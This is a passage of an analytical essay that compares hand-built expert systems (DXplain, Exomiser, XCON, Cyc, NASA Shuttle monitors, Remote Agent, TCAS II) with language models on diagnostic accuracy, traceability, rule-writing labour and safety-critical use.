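The researchers also ran DXplain with only the relevant findings, which is how physicians currently use it. In this test, with laboratory results included, it listed the correct diagnosis in 23 cases, as many as GPT-4. It reached 26 cases only when someone entered everything in the record, which few busy physicians would do.

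The translation also removed some information, because DXplain records laboratory results only in relative terms, such as high or normal, whereas the language models received the actual numbers.

### What a traceable miss is worth

DXplain missed nine diagnoses in every version of the input, although all 36 diseases were in its knowledge base. Feldman and colleagues could trace misses to particular causes:

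- Some patients had a rare disease but only vague findings, such as fever, chills and anaemia. Many diseases fit these about equally well, so DXplain put the common ones first.
- The profile of cryoglobulinemia, a disorder of abnormal blood proteins, lacked one of the proteins found in the patient.
- A patient with bleeding around the brain had no classic signs of it, an unusually long illness, and a scan report saying there was no such bleeding.
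- A patient with aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, had had chest pain for three weeks. DXplain counted such a long history too heavily against the diagnosis.

Editing the knowledge base can fix two of these causes, the missing protein and the wrong weight. Adding the protein is simple. Changing the weight needs more care, because lowering it will move aortic dissection up the list for every patient with long-lasting chest pain, most of whom don't have it. The developers would have to rerun old cases to check that the change did more good than harm. The other two causes are not really mistakes in the knowledge base, since vague findings will always fit many diseases and a scan report that wrongly rules out bleeding could mislead anybody.

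Traceability did not help the patients in those nine cases. The developers looked for a fault because they already knew the right answer, but a physician using DXplain would have seen 25 plausible diseases and no sign that the correct one was missing. The program can show which findings support a disease on its list and which further findings would strengthen the case for it, but this only helps the physician judge the diseases on the list. Most of the benefit of traceability goes to later patients, and only if someone collects the missed diagnoses and corrects the program.

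When a language model misses a diagnosis, its developers have no disease profile to correct, but the model can give its reasons in ordinary English. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* calls this a key strength, because the reasons can help a physician check a suggestion. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* warns that the output can sound convincing even when the reasoning is incomplete or the case doesn't support it. The stated reasons may not describe how the model reached its answer, so a developer can't rely on them to find the fault, but a physician can still compare them with what she sees in the patient.

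Traceability is therefore a good reason for a hospital to prefer DXplain when the two kinds of program are about equally accurate, as they were here, but it would not justify accepting many more missed diagnoses.

### Rare genetic diseases

In a much larger test, a program that relies on hand-built knowledge clearly outperformed language models. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) compared seven language models with Exomiser, a program widely used in genetics laboratories. Exomiser compares a patient's abnormalities, coded in a standard vocabulary, with profiles of known diseases. It can also use the patient's genome, but the researchers withheld it from every program.

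On 5,213 published cases covering 378 genetic diseases, Exomiser ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35.5% of cases and in its top ten in 58.5%. For the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, the corresponding figures were 23.6% and 36.8%. With this many cases, chance can't plausibly explain the 12-point gap in first-place rankings.

The input format probably explains part of the result. A program turned each patient's coded abnormalities, 16 on average, into a standard description, so the language models received no physician's account. Several of the researchers belong to the Monarch Initiative, which developed Exomiser, and the newest of the models dates from early 2025. Even so, hand-built profiles ought to do well on rare diseases, because a language model may have been trained on little text about a disease that affects a few hundred people, while a curator can write its profile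 as carefully as any other.

A test on six patients had the opposite result, though the sample is too small to be conclusive. *Use of GPT-4 to Analyze Medical Records of Patients With Extensive Investigations* (2023) reports that GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis for five of six older patients whose diagnosis had been delayed. The patients' own clinicians listed it for three, and Isabel, a diagnosis program of the same general type as DXplain, listed it for two.

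### The right diagnosis and a wrong list

Language models have improved a good deal since Feldman and colleagues ran their test. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of them, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. As each case unfolds, the model first picks the diseases worth considering (the differential diagnosis), then chooses tests, names the final diagnosis and decides on treatment.

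According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed on the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The paper itself says only that the failure rate "often" exceeded 80%. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* repeats both figures but leaves out the marking scheme, and the figures are hard to reconcile without it.

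Part of the explanation is that the final question is easier, because by then the model has the test results. It gets them even if it failed to suggest the disease or the test. A physician gets results only from tests that someone ordered. If nobody thinks of aortic dissection when a patient arrives with chest pain, nobody may order the scan that would show it.

The rest comes from how the answers were marked. The questions asked the model to select every correct disease, and an answer failed if it missed one or included a wrong one. Suppose a question offers eight diseases and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole list right only 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% of the time, so it fails about 83% of the time. A model that was right about each disease 95% of the time would still fail on about a third of such lists. Naming one final diagnosis gives a model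 far fewer chances to make a mistake.

Many of the failed lists were probably close to correct. Rao and colleagues also report each model's average accuracy across all question types, which was between 81% and 90%. In their statistical analysis, accuracy was only about 21 points lower for differential diagnosis than for final diagnosis, a far smaller gap than the one between the failure rates. They conclude that language models settle too early on a single answer. That may be true, but it can't be inferred from the failure rate, because a list fails whether it has one disease too many or one too few.

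The summary score is the area of a five-sided figure that plots a model's accuracy on each of the five types of question. A model with the same accuracy *s* on all five types scores *s*², so the top score of 0.78 is what a model with about 88% accuracy on every type would get.

Feldman and colleagues had marked more leniently, giving credit if the correct disease appeared anywhere among 25, however implausible the other 24 were. Rao and colleagues tested neither DXplain nor any physicians, so their results don't show whether either would have done better under the stricter marking. They also turned off web search and the models' optional reasoning settings, which probably lowered the scores. But they used public cases that the models may have seen in training, which may have raised them.

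*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (2026) compares language models with physicians on an examination in prenatal diagnosis. Overall, the models matched or beat a mid-career physician, and two of them, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, got every matching question right. But on questions that described a patient, even the best model was up to 25 points behind the chief physician.

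None of these tests compares an expert system with a language model from 2026. DXplain was only three cases ahead of GPT-4 in 2024, and newer models generally beat older ones from the same company in Rao and colleagues' test, so a language model would probably beat DXplain now. Exomiser's lead on rare diseases was much larger, and it is harder to guess whether it still holds.

### Letting the language model do the reading

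DXplain and the language models missed different cases. Between them, the two language models found six of the nine diagnoses that DXplain missed, so the three programs together found 33 of the 36. A combined program might not find all 33, because three lists of 25 can contain up to 75 diseases, and somebody would still have to decide which to take seriously.

A more practical way to combine them is to have the language model read the record and enter the findings into DXplain. This would remove the typing that made MYCIN slow, and let DXplain use all the findings instead of a physician's selection. Feldman and colleagues say their preliminary work suggests a language model can do this reliably, but they give no figures. As with logic solvers, the main risk is mistranslation, such as overlooking the "no" in "no chest pain". A physician would therefore still have to check the list of findings,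 though checking it takes much less time than entering it.

They also suggest using language models to improve DXplain's knowledge base. When a model finds a disease that DXplain missed, the developers could prompt it to explain the diagnosis and look for a gap in the disease's profile. A person would have to check the explanation before changing the knowledge base.

Reese and colleagues cite one combined system with a measured result. It used likelihood ratios to help write the prompt for an older language model, GPT-3.5, and included the correct diagnosis in its top ten for 165 of 238 cases (69%). Its developers had trained it on the same cases, so it might do considerably worse on new patients.

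All these scores are for programs working without the physicians who would use them. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that the test should be whether a program improves care. A 1999 study took a step towards this, using the same 36 cases that Feldman and colleagues later used. Students, residents and senior physicians diagnosed the cases before and after consulting one of two decision-support programs. They listed the correct diagnosis more often afterwards, and the students improved most. The same design would work for testing DXplain with a language model entering the findings.

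## The labour of writing and maintaining rules

Adding a missing protein to one of DXplain's disease profiles is simple, but the program has thousands of profiles, and its developers have been writing and correcting them for four decades. All hand-built programs need this kind of work for as long as people use them. The benefits may far outweigh the work for a narrow task, but it is much less clear that anyone has the resources to do it for a broad one.

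### Getting rules out of experts

Knowledge acquisition is the work of turning an expert's know-how into rules. McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) describes it in unusual detail. McDermott built the program R1, later renamed XCON, for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. For each order, somebody had to work out which parts were missing and where everything would go in the cabinets.

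1. Interview. In December 1978 McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent several days at Digital learning the basics. An engineer there had already divided the job into smaller tasks, and gave him two thick manuals.
2. Draft rules. McDermott wrote about 250 rules in about three months. One of them has eight conditions. Roughly, if the program has chosen a module that connects terminals, and has found enough free slots for it but no panel space, then it should check for panel space next.
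3. Test cases. R1 configured some orders, and Digital's experts looked for mistakes in the results.
4. Correction. When an expert found a mistake, he and McDermott discussed when R1's action was wrong and what it should have done. McDermott then wrote a rule to correct it. He often wrote several more, because the mistake had reminded the expert of related problems.

Steps 3 and 4 then repeat until mistakes become rare. Test cases matter because experts can often spot a mistake they would never have thought to warn anyone about. This partly avoids the problem of tacit knowledge, since an expert only has to say what is wrong with the diagram in front of him.

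Writing rules for an expert system is slow, and a faster computer does little to help. Developers can reuse an inference engine across many subjects, as they did with EMYCIN, but each new subject needs its own rules, most of which come from conversations with experts who have other work to do. People in the field called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

It is also hard to predict how long the work will take. After the first 250 rules, R1 could configure simple orders, and McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By September 1979 it had about 750 rules, because special situations had needed twice as many as the basic task. A working demonstration was therefore a poor guide to how much work the finished program would take.

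Checking R1's work also took experts' time. That autumn, six of them examined its output for 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest, or about 58 hours in all. If all six attended throughout, that was about 350 hours of skilled work. They found 12 mistakes, nearly all in details that Digital's human configurers didn't work out at all. R1 therefore got at least 38 of the 50 orders (76%) completely right, just above the 75% that McDermott had promised. But he and a Digital engineer corrected the mistakes after every ten orders, so the test was partly another round of knowledge acquisition.

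Sometimes no single expert knows enough. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes Pride, a program that helped Xerox engineers design the parts of a copier that move the paper. Some engineers specialised in rollers and others in belts or vacuum. Some could produce a plausible design but couldn't tell whether it would work. Pride's developers assumed that some knowledge would always be missing, so they built an assistant that asked the engineer for guidance when its suggestions failed.

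### What XCON earned and what it cost

XCON was a commercial success. According to Bobrow and colleagues, it configured over 97% of the orders for Digital's VAX-11 computers by 1986. Teaching notes from Middlesex University, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, give an accuracy of 95–98% and 80,000 orders by the same year. The notes also give savings of $25 million a year, but not who calculated this or how.

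Savings that large are believable because customers paid only once their machines worked, so a missing part could delay payment. Bobrow and colleagues report that developing the first version into the 1986 system took over 50 person-years. Even at a generous $200,000 each, 50 person-years would have cost $10 million, less than half of one year's reported savings.

Configuring computers suited rules unusually well. McDermott found that if R1 placed components in the right order, it never had to undo a step, so each rule only had to specify what to do next. Experts could also agree on whether a configuration was correct, whereas MYCIN's judges often disagreed about prescriptions. Digital had already failed three times to automate the job with conventional programs, partly because the knowledge in them was hard to see and change.

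XCON kept growing, and by 1986 it had about 3,500 rules. Digital had added roughly 2,500 of them. According to Bobrow and colleagues, half of the added rules refined what the program already did, about 35% handled new types of computer, and about 15% extended the job to tasks such as laying out cables and planning where to put the racks. Much of the growth therefore came about because XCON was successful and Digital gave it more to do.

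XCON's later rules took far more labour than its first ones. McDermott reached 750 rules in less than a person-year, which is under 2.7 hours per rule for a 2,000-hour working year. The next 2,500 rules took 50 person-years, or 40 hours each. The comparison is rough, because the later effort also went into changing old rules and making the program faster. Still, an estimate based on the first version would have understated the labour per additional rule by a factor of about 15.

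*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON, also called R1, had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or about 12 every working day. Wright (1993), describing a later configuration program, calls this upkeep the most serious drawback of R1's rules.

Rules interact, so they become harder to change as their number grows. A set of 250 rules contains about 31,000 pairs, and a set of 6,200 contains about 19 million. Most pairs of XCON's rules never affected each other, because each rule belonged to a particular subtask, but programmers had to know which pairs did. When two rules applied, XCON's engine preferred the one that took more facts into account, so adding a more detailed rule could stop an existing one from firing.

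Digital responded with RIME, a new rule language intended to make XCON easier to maintain. Soloway and colleagues assessed the potential of a version of XCON that Digital was still writing in RIME. They judged that the old version performed satisfactorily but was increasingly difficult to change. Their paper is evidence that the problem was serious, but it came too early to show whether RIME solved it. Digital did not abandon the approach. In 1989 members of its expert-systems team published *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, about the lessons of a decade of building configuration systems.

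Changes in Digital's products would also have been a problem for a learned model, because new components have no past orders to train on. The turnover in XCON's rules shows that rules are expensive to maintain in a changing business, but not that a model trained on old orders would have been cheaper.

### Writing down common sense

XCON's makers could at least list the Digital products it had to cover. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project had no such limit, because he wanted it to contain the common sense that people bring to every subject.

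According to Lenat and Marcus, the staff decided what to write by looking in ordinary texts for places where readers rely on something unstated. If somebody leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers take "its" to mean the horse's, but if "head" is changed to "roof", they take it to mean the barn's. They know this because horses have heads and barns have roofs. A member of staff would make each fact as general as possible, such as "animals have heads", and then add related facts, for example that an animal has only one head, keeps it for life and does not share it with another animal.

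Cyc's staff saved an enormous amount of work by writing general rules. For the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, a separate rule for each pair, such as one stating that a moose is not a mouse, would have meant about 100 million rules. The staff instead gave Cyc the standard biological classification and a single rule that two groups share no members unless one contains the other. Software tools also suggested generalisations and flagged existing assertions that seemed to contradict a new one.

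Even with this help, Lenat and Marcus put the total effort at 2,000 person-years over four decades. When the company, Cycorp, tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and the number of managers grew. In the 2025 essay *Cyc*, Liu gives totals of 30 million rules and $200 million, or less than $7 per rule.

| Work | Rules or assertions | Effort | Average time for each |
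|---|---|---|---|
| First version of R1 | 750 | Under 1 person-year | Under 2.7 hours |
| Rules added to XCON by 1986 | About 2,500 | Over 50 person-years | Over 40 hours |
| Cyc | About 30 million | About 2,000 person-years | About 8 minutes |

Cyc's low average is unsurprising, because an assertion such as "barns have roofs" takes much less thought than an XCON rule with eight conditions. Cyc was expensive because common sense requires so many assertions.

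Besides writing assertions, Lenat's team had to write more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners to replace Cyc's general theorem prover, which they had switched off. When a new application ran too slowly, the team showed Cyc's reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided such long chains of steps. The team often turned the answer into another reasoner. The bottleneck of getting knowledge from people therefore recurred, because people also had to explain how they think quickly.

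### Whether Cyc failed

Lenat expected people to write Cyc's rules by hand only until it knew enough to learn by reading and, eventually, by running its own experiments. According to Liu, this never happened, and the project failed. *Obituary for Cyc* (mjtsai, 2025) quotes an abstract in which Liu adds that all of Cyc's known commercial uses depend on standard methods, and that companies such as Oracle and IBM sell much the same services.

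Cyc's supporters can point to working applications. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that the company Lucid was adapting Cyc to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. In another project, Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing by combining an organisational chart, which showed that two people had once sat next to each other, with its existing rule that people who sit next to each other know each other.

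A bank could have written that rule itself in a few minutes, but it might not have realised that it needed to, which is the best argument for a broad store of common sense. But Cyc's general knowledge did not remove the need to acquire knowledge for each new application. Lucid's chief executive said that the company interviewed experts and read the customer's documents each time.

Lenat and Marcus describe a medical research project in which Cyc looked for reasons a particular genetic mutation might cause a disease. One explanation linked the mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps, one of which predicted that the patient would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D. Researchers could check such predictions against patient records. This is a good use of a readable chain of reasoning, but the accounts of these projects come mostly from people involved with Cyc and give no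 error rates.

Another defence of Cyc is that too few people worked on it. Its team had about 50 people, while neural networks attracted thousands of researchers. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) report a steady decline in academic jobs and students in knowledge representation, the field to which Cyc belongs. They point out that neural networks also needed people to persist with them while the approach was unfashionable.

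I find this defence only partly convincing. Cyc had four decades of funding, far more than most research projects get. Its owner's restrictions also helped keep followers away. Chaudhri and colleagues say limited access has made it hard for a community to form around Cyc. A free version, OpenCyc, contained only a small fraction of the knowledge base.

The secrecy also prevents independent researchers from running a fair test, in which they would give the full system new questions, then remove its common-sense rules and measure how much worse it did. In 1995 Lenat wrote that nobody knew how far people would get with something simpler than Cyc, and that they would find out from experience. Chaudhri and colleagues think the question remains open, but acknowledge great progress on many of the tasks Lenat had in mind, such as translation and understanding speech. Much of that progress came from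 neural networks.

The Winograd schema challenge tests whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. Its designers expected it to require common sense, but programs passed it without explicit common-sense knowledge. Their success weakens the case that somebody has to write common sense down, though it doesn't prove that a learned model's common sense is reliable. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, but a person can accept this and still think Lenat chose the wrong way to supply it.

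Cyc failed by Lenat's own standard because it never began to learn for itself. It may still have been a good expert system, but only Cycorp has the means to determine that.

Chaudhri and colleagues propose a new shared, open-source collection of knowledge, run by a non-profit foundation. The proposal came out of a 2025 workshop of more than 50 researchers. Programmers would install a module of knowledge as easily as they install other software, and each item would come with its source and the circumstances in which it applies. The organisers would begin with particular tasks instead of trying to cover all of common sense first, which seems a sensible response to Cyc's history. However, the proposal contains no estimate of how much labour the collection would need.

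### Rules that a language model drafts

Chaudhri and colleagues hope that language models will do much of this labour. A model could write down knowledge about a subject from its training data, interview an expert and turn the answers into rules, or help an ordinary user contribute to a large knowledge base. They insist that people must still review the results.

Lenat and Marcus describe an early attempt to have GPT-3 translate a question into Cyc's logical language. The question was whether the listener had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. GPT-3's translation had the date touching the object, left out the listener, and got several terms wrong, though it looked nearly right at first. Lenat and Marcus still thought it might be a useful first draft for Cyc to repair.

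GPT-3 is several generations old, and newer models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. A program can also catch many of them. For example, an existing rule that dates can't touch things would let it reject GPT-3's version. A rule that makes sense but is false is much harder to catch. Suppose a hospital's policy requires a specialist's approval before anyone *over 75* gets a certain drug, and a model writes the rule for anyone *75 or over*. The model's rule doesn't contradict any existing rule, and tests will miss the error unless they include a patient who is exactly 75.

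There is little measured evidence on how often this happens. Chaudhri and colleagues write that current systems can greatly reduce the manual work of turning documents into formal rules, but they give no error rates, and the source they cite for such systems is an Amazon blog post about Amazon's own product. They also say that using language models to write foundational knowledge, such as facts about time and space, is under-explored. Success with formal proofs in mathematics is not much of a guide, because a proof checker can't compare a rule with a hospital policy written in English.

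If a model drafted 2,000 rules from a hospital's guidelines and 5% of them were wrong, an expert who spent six minutes comparing each rule with the guideline would still need 200 hours to check them all. If the expert caught four in five of the errors, 20 wrong rules would remain.

- The review takes 200 hours. At McDermott's early rate of up to 2.7 hours a rule, writing them by hand might have taken about 5,300.
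- The draft contains 100 faulty rules. The expert finds 80 and misses 20.

To save time, the hospital might check only a random sample of the rules. Reading 300 would take 30 hours, but even if the expert found no errors, by the rule of three, there could still be up to about 20 faulty rules among the 2,000, and one of them might set a dose. A sensible hospital would read every rule that could seriously harm someone and sample the rest.

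Reading a model's draft of the rules won't reliably reveal what it leaves out. R1's experts found missing rules because real orders came out wrong, and a model's draft would need the same kind of test. The model can help with testing by proposing a correction whenever a case fails and rerunning all the old cases. But it might pass a test by adding a rule that fits only that one case, so a person has to read the corrections.

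Models could help even more with maintenance. When Digital released a new component, a model could have read the manual, proposed changes to XCON's rules and listed the old orders whose configurations would change. An engineer would then have reviewed those differences instead of searching thousands of rules for the ones to edit. Nobody knows how much of XCON's maintenance work this would have saved, but programs are well suited to finding the affected rules.

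Most of the properties claimed for rules don't depend on who wrote the rules. The inference engine executes a model-written rule like any other, so its conclusions still come with an exact trace, and the same input still gives the same output. People can still read the rules to see which subjects they leave out, and can correct a faulty rule, although the correction may be lost if somebody later asks the model to rewrite the whole set.

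When a language model writes the rules, the property most at risk is that each rule has a known source. A physician who supplied a rule to MYCIN could at least answer questions about it, whereas a language model may give a convincing reason for a rule that has no identifiable source. A hospital can restore much of this traceability by requiring every rule to cite a passage in a guideline and recording who compared the two. An expert has to make this comparison only once for each version of a rule, but a physician who takes advice directly from a language model has to check each new answer.

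## Rules in aircraft, spacecraft and industrial plant

A faulty rule in a spacecraft or a power station can kill people, not just delay a computer delivery as one in XCON could. Engineers in these fields have therefore been careful about how much authority they give a program. Some of the programs they have used are expert systems in the strict sense. Others are ordinary software with hand-written decision logic, so we can learn less from them about inference engines and traces.

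### Watching the Space Shuttle

In the mid-1980s, NASA's Mission Control in Houston still ran on a single mainframe that displayed telemetry, the measurements sent down from the Shuttle, mostly as screens of text. Flight controllers had to work out from the numbers what was happening on board. Sometimes they copied figures from a screen by hand and typed them into a personal computer for analysis. NASA wanted to fly more missions without adding many staff. Roughly half its workforce were Apollo veterans within five years of retirement, and NASA wanted to record what they knew before they left.

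The Real Time Data System project began in 1987, according to *Advanced Automation in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (Heindel, Rasmussen and McFarland, 1991). *Space Shuttle telemetry monitoring by expert systems in mission control* (Muratore, Heindel and colleagues, 1989) describes the project's first two expert systems, which monitored the Shuttle's communications and its main engines. Controllers first used them on STS-26, the first flight after the Challenger accident.

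These were expert systems by the project's own definition, given in *Real Time Data System (RTDS)*, which requires knowledge to be stored as data rather than in program code and to include rules of thumb as well as algorithms. The communications system had about 500 if-then rules, run by a general-purpose inference engine called CLIPS. CLIPS couldn't run them all on every new second of data, so the developers picked out about 100 rules that could detect a fault, which it could run two or three times a second. The other rules ran only when one of those 100 detected a fault. The program therefore slowed down slightly when a fault appeared, which the developers accepted because controllers didn't notice the delay.

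Getting the rules right turned out to be only part of the job. Two of them concerned the small jets that steer the Shuttle:

- If the computer has commanded a jet to fire and the pressure in its chamber is low, the jet has failed off.
- If the computer has not commanded a jet to fire and the pressure in its chamber is high, the jet has failed on.

Both rules are correct, but they can report a failure in a healthy jet if the program compares values from different seconds. When the jet starts firing, the new command is on and the previous second's pressure is low, so comparing them makes the first rule report a failure. Comparing the old command with the new pressure makes the second rule report one instead. The developers avoided this by storing each second's measurements together and making every rule use values from the same second. At least one other large NASA system and two commercial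 products kept only the latest value of each measurement, regardless of when it had arrived. A program that checked the two rules for conflicts and gaps would have found nothing wrong in any of these systems.

The expert systems advised the people who made the decisions. A related program took wind reports from the landing sites, calculated the crosswind on each runway and compared it with NASA's written limits. Previously, the flight director had listened to the reports and looked up the limits on a paper graph, for several runways and in very changeable winds. The program automated this lookup, but the flight director kept final authority over where and whether to land.

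On several flights the new system alerted controllers to problems before they had noticed them on the old displays. Part of this advantage came from the new workstations rather than the rules, because they showed telemetry three to four seconds earlier than the mainframe did. In some cases NASA removed the mainframe displays. Heindel and colleagues report that most of the prototypes were good enough to go into regular service. Unlike MYCIN, these systems were used in practice over many missions, although the favourable accounts come from the people who built them.

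### When the data went bad

In *DESSY*, Land, Malin and Culp write more openly about what went wrong. DESSY was an expert system for the Shuttle's robot arm. Its prototype monitored the pedestals that roll the arm in and out of the payload bay and the latches that hold it in place. NASA demonstrated it on two missions.

DESSY's worst problem was unreliable telemetry. The Shuttle regularly passed through a zone where it could not send data to the ground. During these gaps, DESSY's data source might replay the last four or five seconds repeatedly. Just before and after a gap, individual readings flipped between 0 and 1. DESSY also received a data-quality score, but the score often dropped only after the rules had drawn conclusions from bad readings.

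To deal with this, Land and colleagues made DESSY switch off many of its rules when the quality rating fell below 100, and require more than one kind of evidence before drawing a conclusion. For example, one rule said roughly that the arm's pedestals had reached their stowed position if they were already moving towards it, at least one of two switches there had closed, and the last command was to stow them. DESSY could therefore reach the right conclusion even if one switch was broken, and a false signal could not mislead it without the right command. Other rules corrected mistaken conclusions once good data returned, so nobody had to restart the program. Controllers could also grey out DESSY's conclusions and go on using the raw data.

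An early version of DESSY failed for a reason unrelated to telemetry. Some of its rules relied on the crew and controllers following a particular operating procedure. When somebody broke that procedure during a training simulation, DESSY could no longer track what was happening. The developers then removed all such rules and kept only those that depended on what the hardware could physically do. The removed rules had used the prescribed procedure to predict people's actions, so they failed when people departed from it, which is when controllers might have wanted help.

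Other expert systems in aerospace had the same advisory role. Simmons's *ISTAR* describes one that took five years to develop from a prototype into an operational system and supported five missions of an upper-stage rocket. *A knowledge-based flight status monitor for real-time application in digital avionics systems* describes a rule-based program that advised engineers on the ground during test flights of new aircraft. During a launch in India in the 1990s, a similar program assisted the range safety officer, whose job includes deciding whether to destroy a rocket that strays off course.

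NASA was slower to turn its own written rules into software. Bell, Kortenkamp and Zaientz, in *Real-time monitoring of ECLSS flight rules*, report that the International Space Station had thousands of flight rules, all in Microsoft Word documents, and that highly trained controllers monitored them by hand. The rules were explicit, but applying them still depended on people who knew how to interpret them. The paper proposes a language for writing the rules so that a computer could read them and check them against live data.

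### Remote Agent

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent command Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. Remote Agent was symbolic AI, but not a rule-based expert system. One of its three components planned activities to meet the mission's goals. Another diagnosed faults by comparing the spacecraft's behaviour with a written model of its equipment. The third, the executive, was a large LISP program that carried out the plans by running many tasks at once.

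The developers found and fixed between 100 and 200 bugs in the program over 18 months. They tested mostly on simple simulators because the realistic ones were scarce and slow. McHale quotes a team member as saying they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth. The developers also made sure that a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could shut the experiment down.

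A separate group at NASA had already examined part of the executive in 1997, using SPIN, a model-checking program that explores every order in which several tasks can take their steps. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe the work in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. They first had to reduce about 3,000 lines of LISP to a 500-line model, which took 12 person-weeks. Each run then took at most 20 seconds and covered up to 200,000 states. SPIN found five errors. One only wasted time, but the other four could make tasks interfere with one another, and the developers said testing would probably have missed them.

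Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on the morning of 17 May. At seven the next morning, it failed to shut down the ion engine when expected, according to SpaceDaily. The executive had stopped issuing commands while the rest of the software kept running. The fault was a deadlock, in which two tasks, A and B, each wait for the other. Each task does some work, signals the other and then waits for a signal back. A counter records how many signals have arrived.

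1. Before going to sleep, A checks the counter to see whether B has sent a new signal. It has not, so A decides to sleep.
2. Before A actually goes to sleep, the computer switches to B.
3. B sends its signal. The signal raises the counter and would wake A if A were asleep, but A is still awake, so it has no effect on A.
4. B waits for A's next signal.
5. The computer switches back to A, which has already made its decision and goes to sleep without checking the counter again.
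6. A is now waiting for a signal that B has already sent, and B is waiting for one that A will never send.

The programmer had included the counter to stop A from missing a signal, but left a gap between checking it and acting on it. The fix is a critical section, a stretch of code that the computer must finish before switching to another task. It must contain both the check and the step that puts A to sleep, so that B's signal can arrive only before A checks or after A is asleep.

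The gap was so short that the fault could occur only with very unlucky timing. By the rule of three, even 3,000 failure-free test runs identical to the flight would have ruled out only failure rates above about one in a thousand. The ground tests also could not reproduce the flight's timing exactly.

Havelund and colleagues had found the same mistake with the SPIN model checker in 1997, in a different part of the executive. The faulty code that flew was written later, and nobody had run SPIN on it. They explain that their first analysis was meant to evaluate the method, and that they had neither the assignment nor the resources to analyse the whole program. After the failure, they gave themselves a weekend to find the bug without being told where it was. Some of the group read the code, recognised the pattern from 1997 and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. Others modelled those lines,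 and by Sunday SPIN had reported the deadlock.

The case is usually cited in favour of formal methods, and fairly so, but it also shows how easily a guarantee can lapse when somebody adds new code. Remote Agent was readable because of its goals, plans and model of the spacecraft, but the fault was in the software that ran them. The program would have stopped even if they had all been perfect.

The spacecraft was never in danger. Remote Agent had met about 70% of its objectives before the fault, and it completed the rest in a six-hour run that Friday. The team had a patch ready by then, but the mission's managers decided that installing it with barely any testing was riskier than leaving the bug in place.

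### Two ways to avoid a collision

Airliners around the world carry TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system that has given pilots spoken instructions such as "Climb, climb" for decades. A pilot who hears this instruction has about five seconds to begin climbing, whereas the user of an expert system usually has time to think about its advice. TCAS II uses hand-written decision logic, but it is not an expert system because its conditions and thresholds are part of an ordinary program with no separate rule base or inference engine.

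TCAS II exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance to each one by the closing speed. At 8,000 feet, it can order a climb or descent when that time falls to 25 seconds, provided the aircraft are also close enough in height. Two aircraft closing at 720 knots, or 0.2 nautical miles a second, reach this time threshold when they are five nautical miles apart.

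The formula fails when aircraft drift together slowly. Two aircraft half a mile apart and closing at 20 knots have 90 seconds left by this calculation, but a slight turn by either pilot could bring them together much sooner. The designers therefore added a minimum distance, 0.55 miles at that height, within which the system treats an aircraft as a threat whatever the closing speed. Much of TCAS II developed this way, with designers starting from a simple rule and adding others for situations where it failed.

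Accidents revealed some of those situations. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS II instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller told the first crew to descend and they obeyed him, so both aircraft descended. TCAS II could reverse its advice in some encounters but did not in this one. The main failures were human and organisational, since the two sources of instructions should never have competed. Still, designers added rules in a later version, 7.1, to recognise when an aircraft is moving against its advice and to reverse the other aircraft's instructions.

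In the late 2000s, Mykel Kochenderfer and his colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory began work for the American aviation regulator on a replacement, ACAS X. Its designers specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be. A computer then works out the best advice for every situation and stores it in a very large table, which replaces the handwritten decision rules.

An invented example shows how the optimisation compares alerting now with waiting. A collision has a penalty of 1,000 and an alert has a penalty of 5. Another aircraft is climbing towards yours, and it will either keep climbing, with probability *p*, or level off. If it keeps climbing, the chance of a collision is 1% with an alert now and 2% with an alert one second later. If it levels off, there is no danger.

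- Alerting now costs 5 + 1,000 × 0.01*p* = 5 + 10*p*.
- Waiting costs nothing if the aircraft levels off. If it keeps climbing, the best action a second later is to alert, at a cost of 5 + 1,000 × 0.02 = 25. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 25*p*.

The two are equal when *p* is one third. The table should give "wait" below that value and "alert" above it. The real calculation starts from the moment of closest approach and works backwards a second at a time, so the cost of waiting assumes the best decisions in the time that remains. It covers millions of combinations of relative height, climb rates, time remaining and previous advice. In flight, the system allows for measurement errors by averaging the costs over the situations the aircraft might be in.

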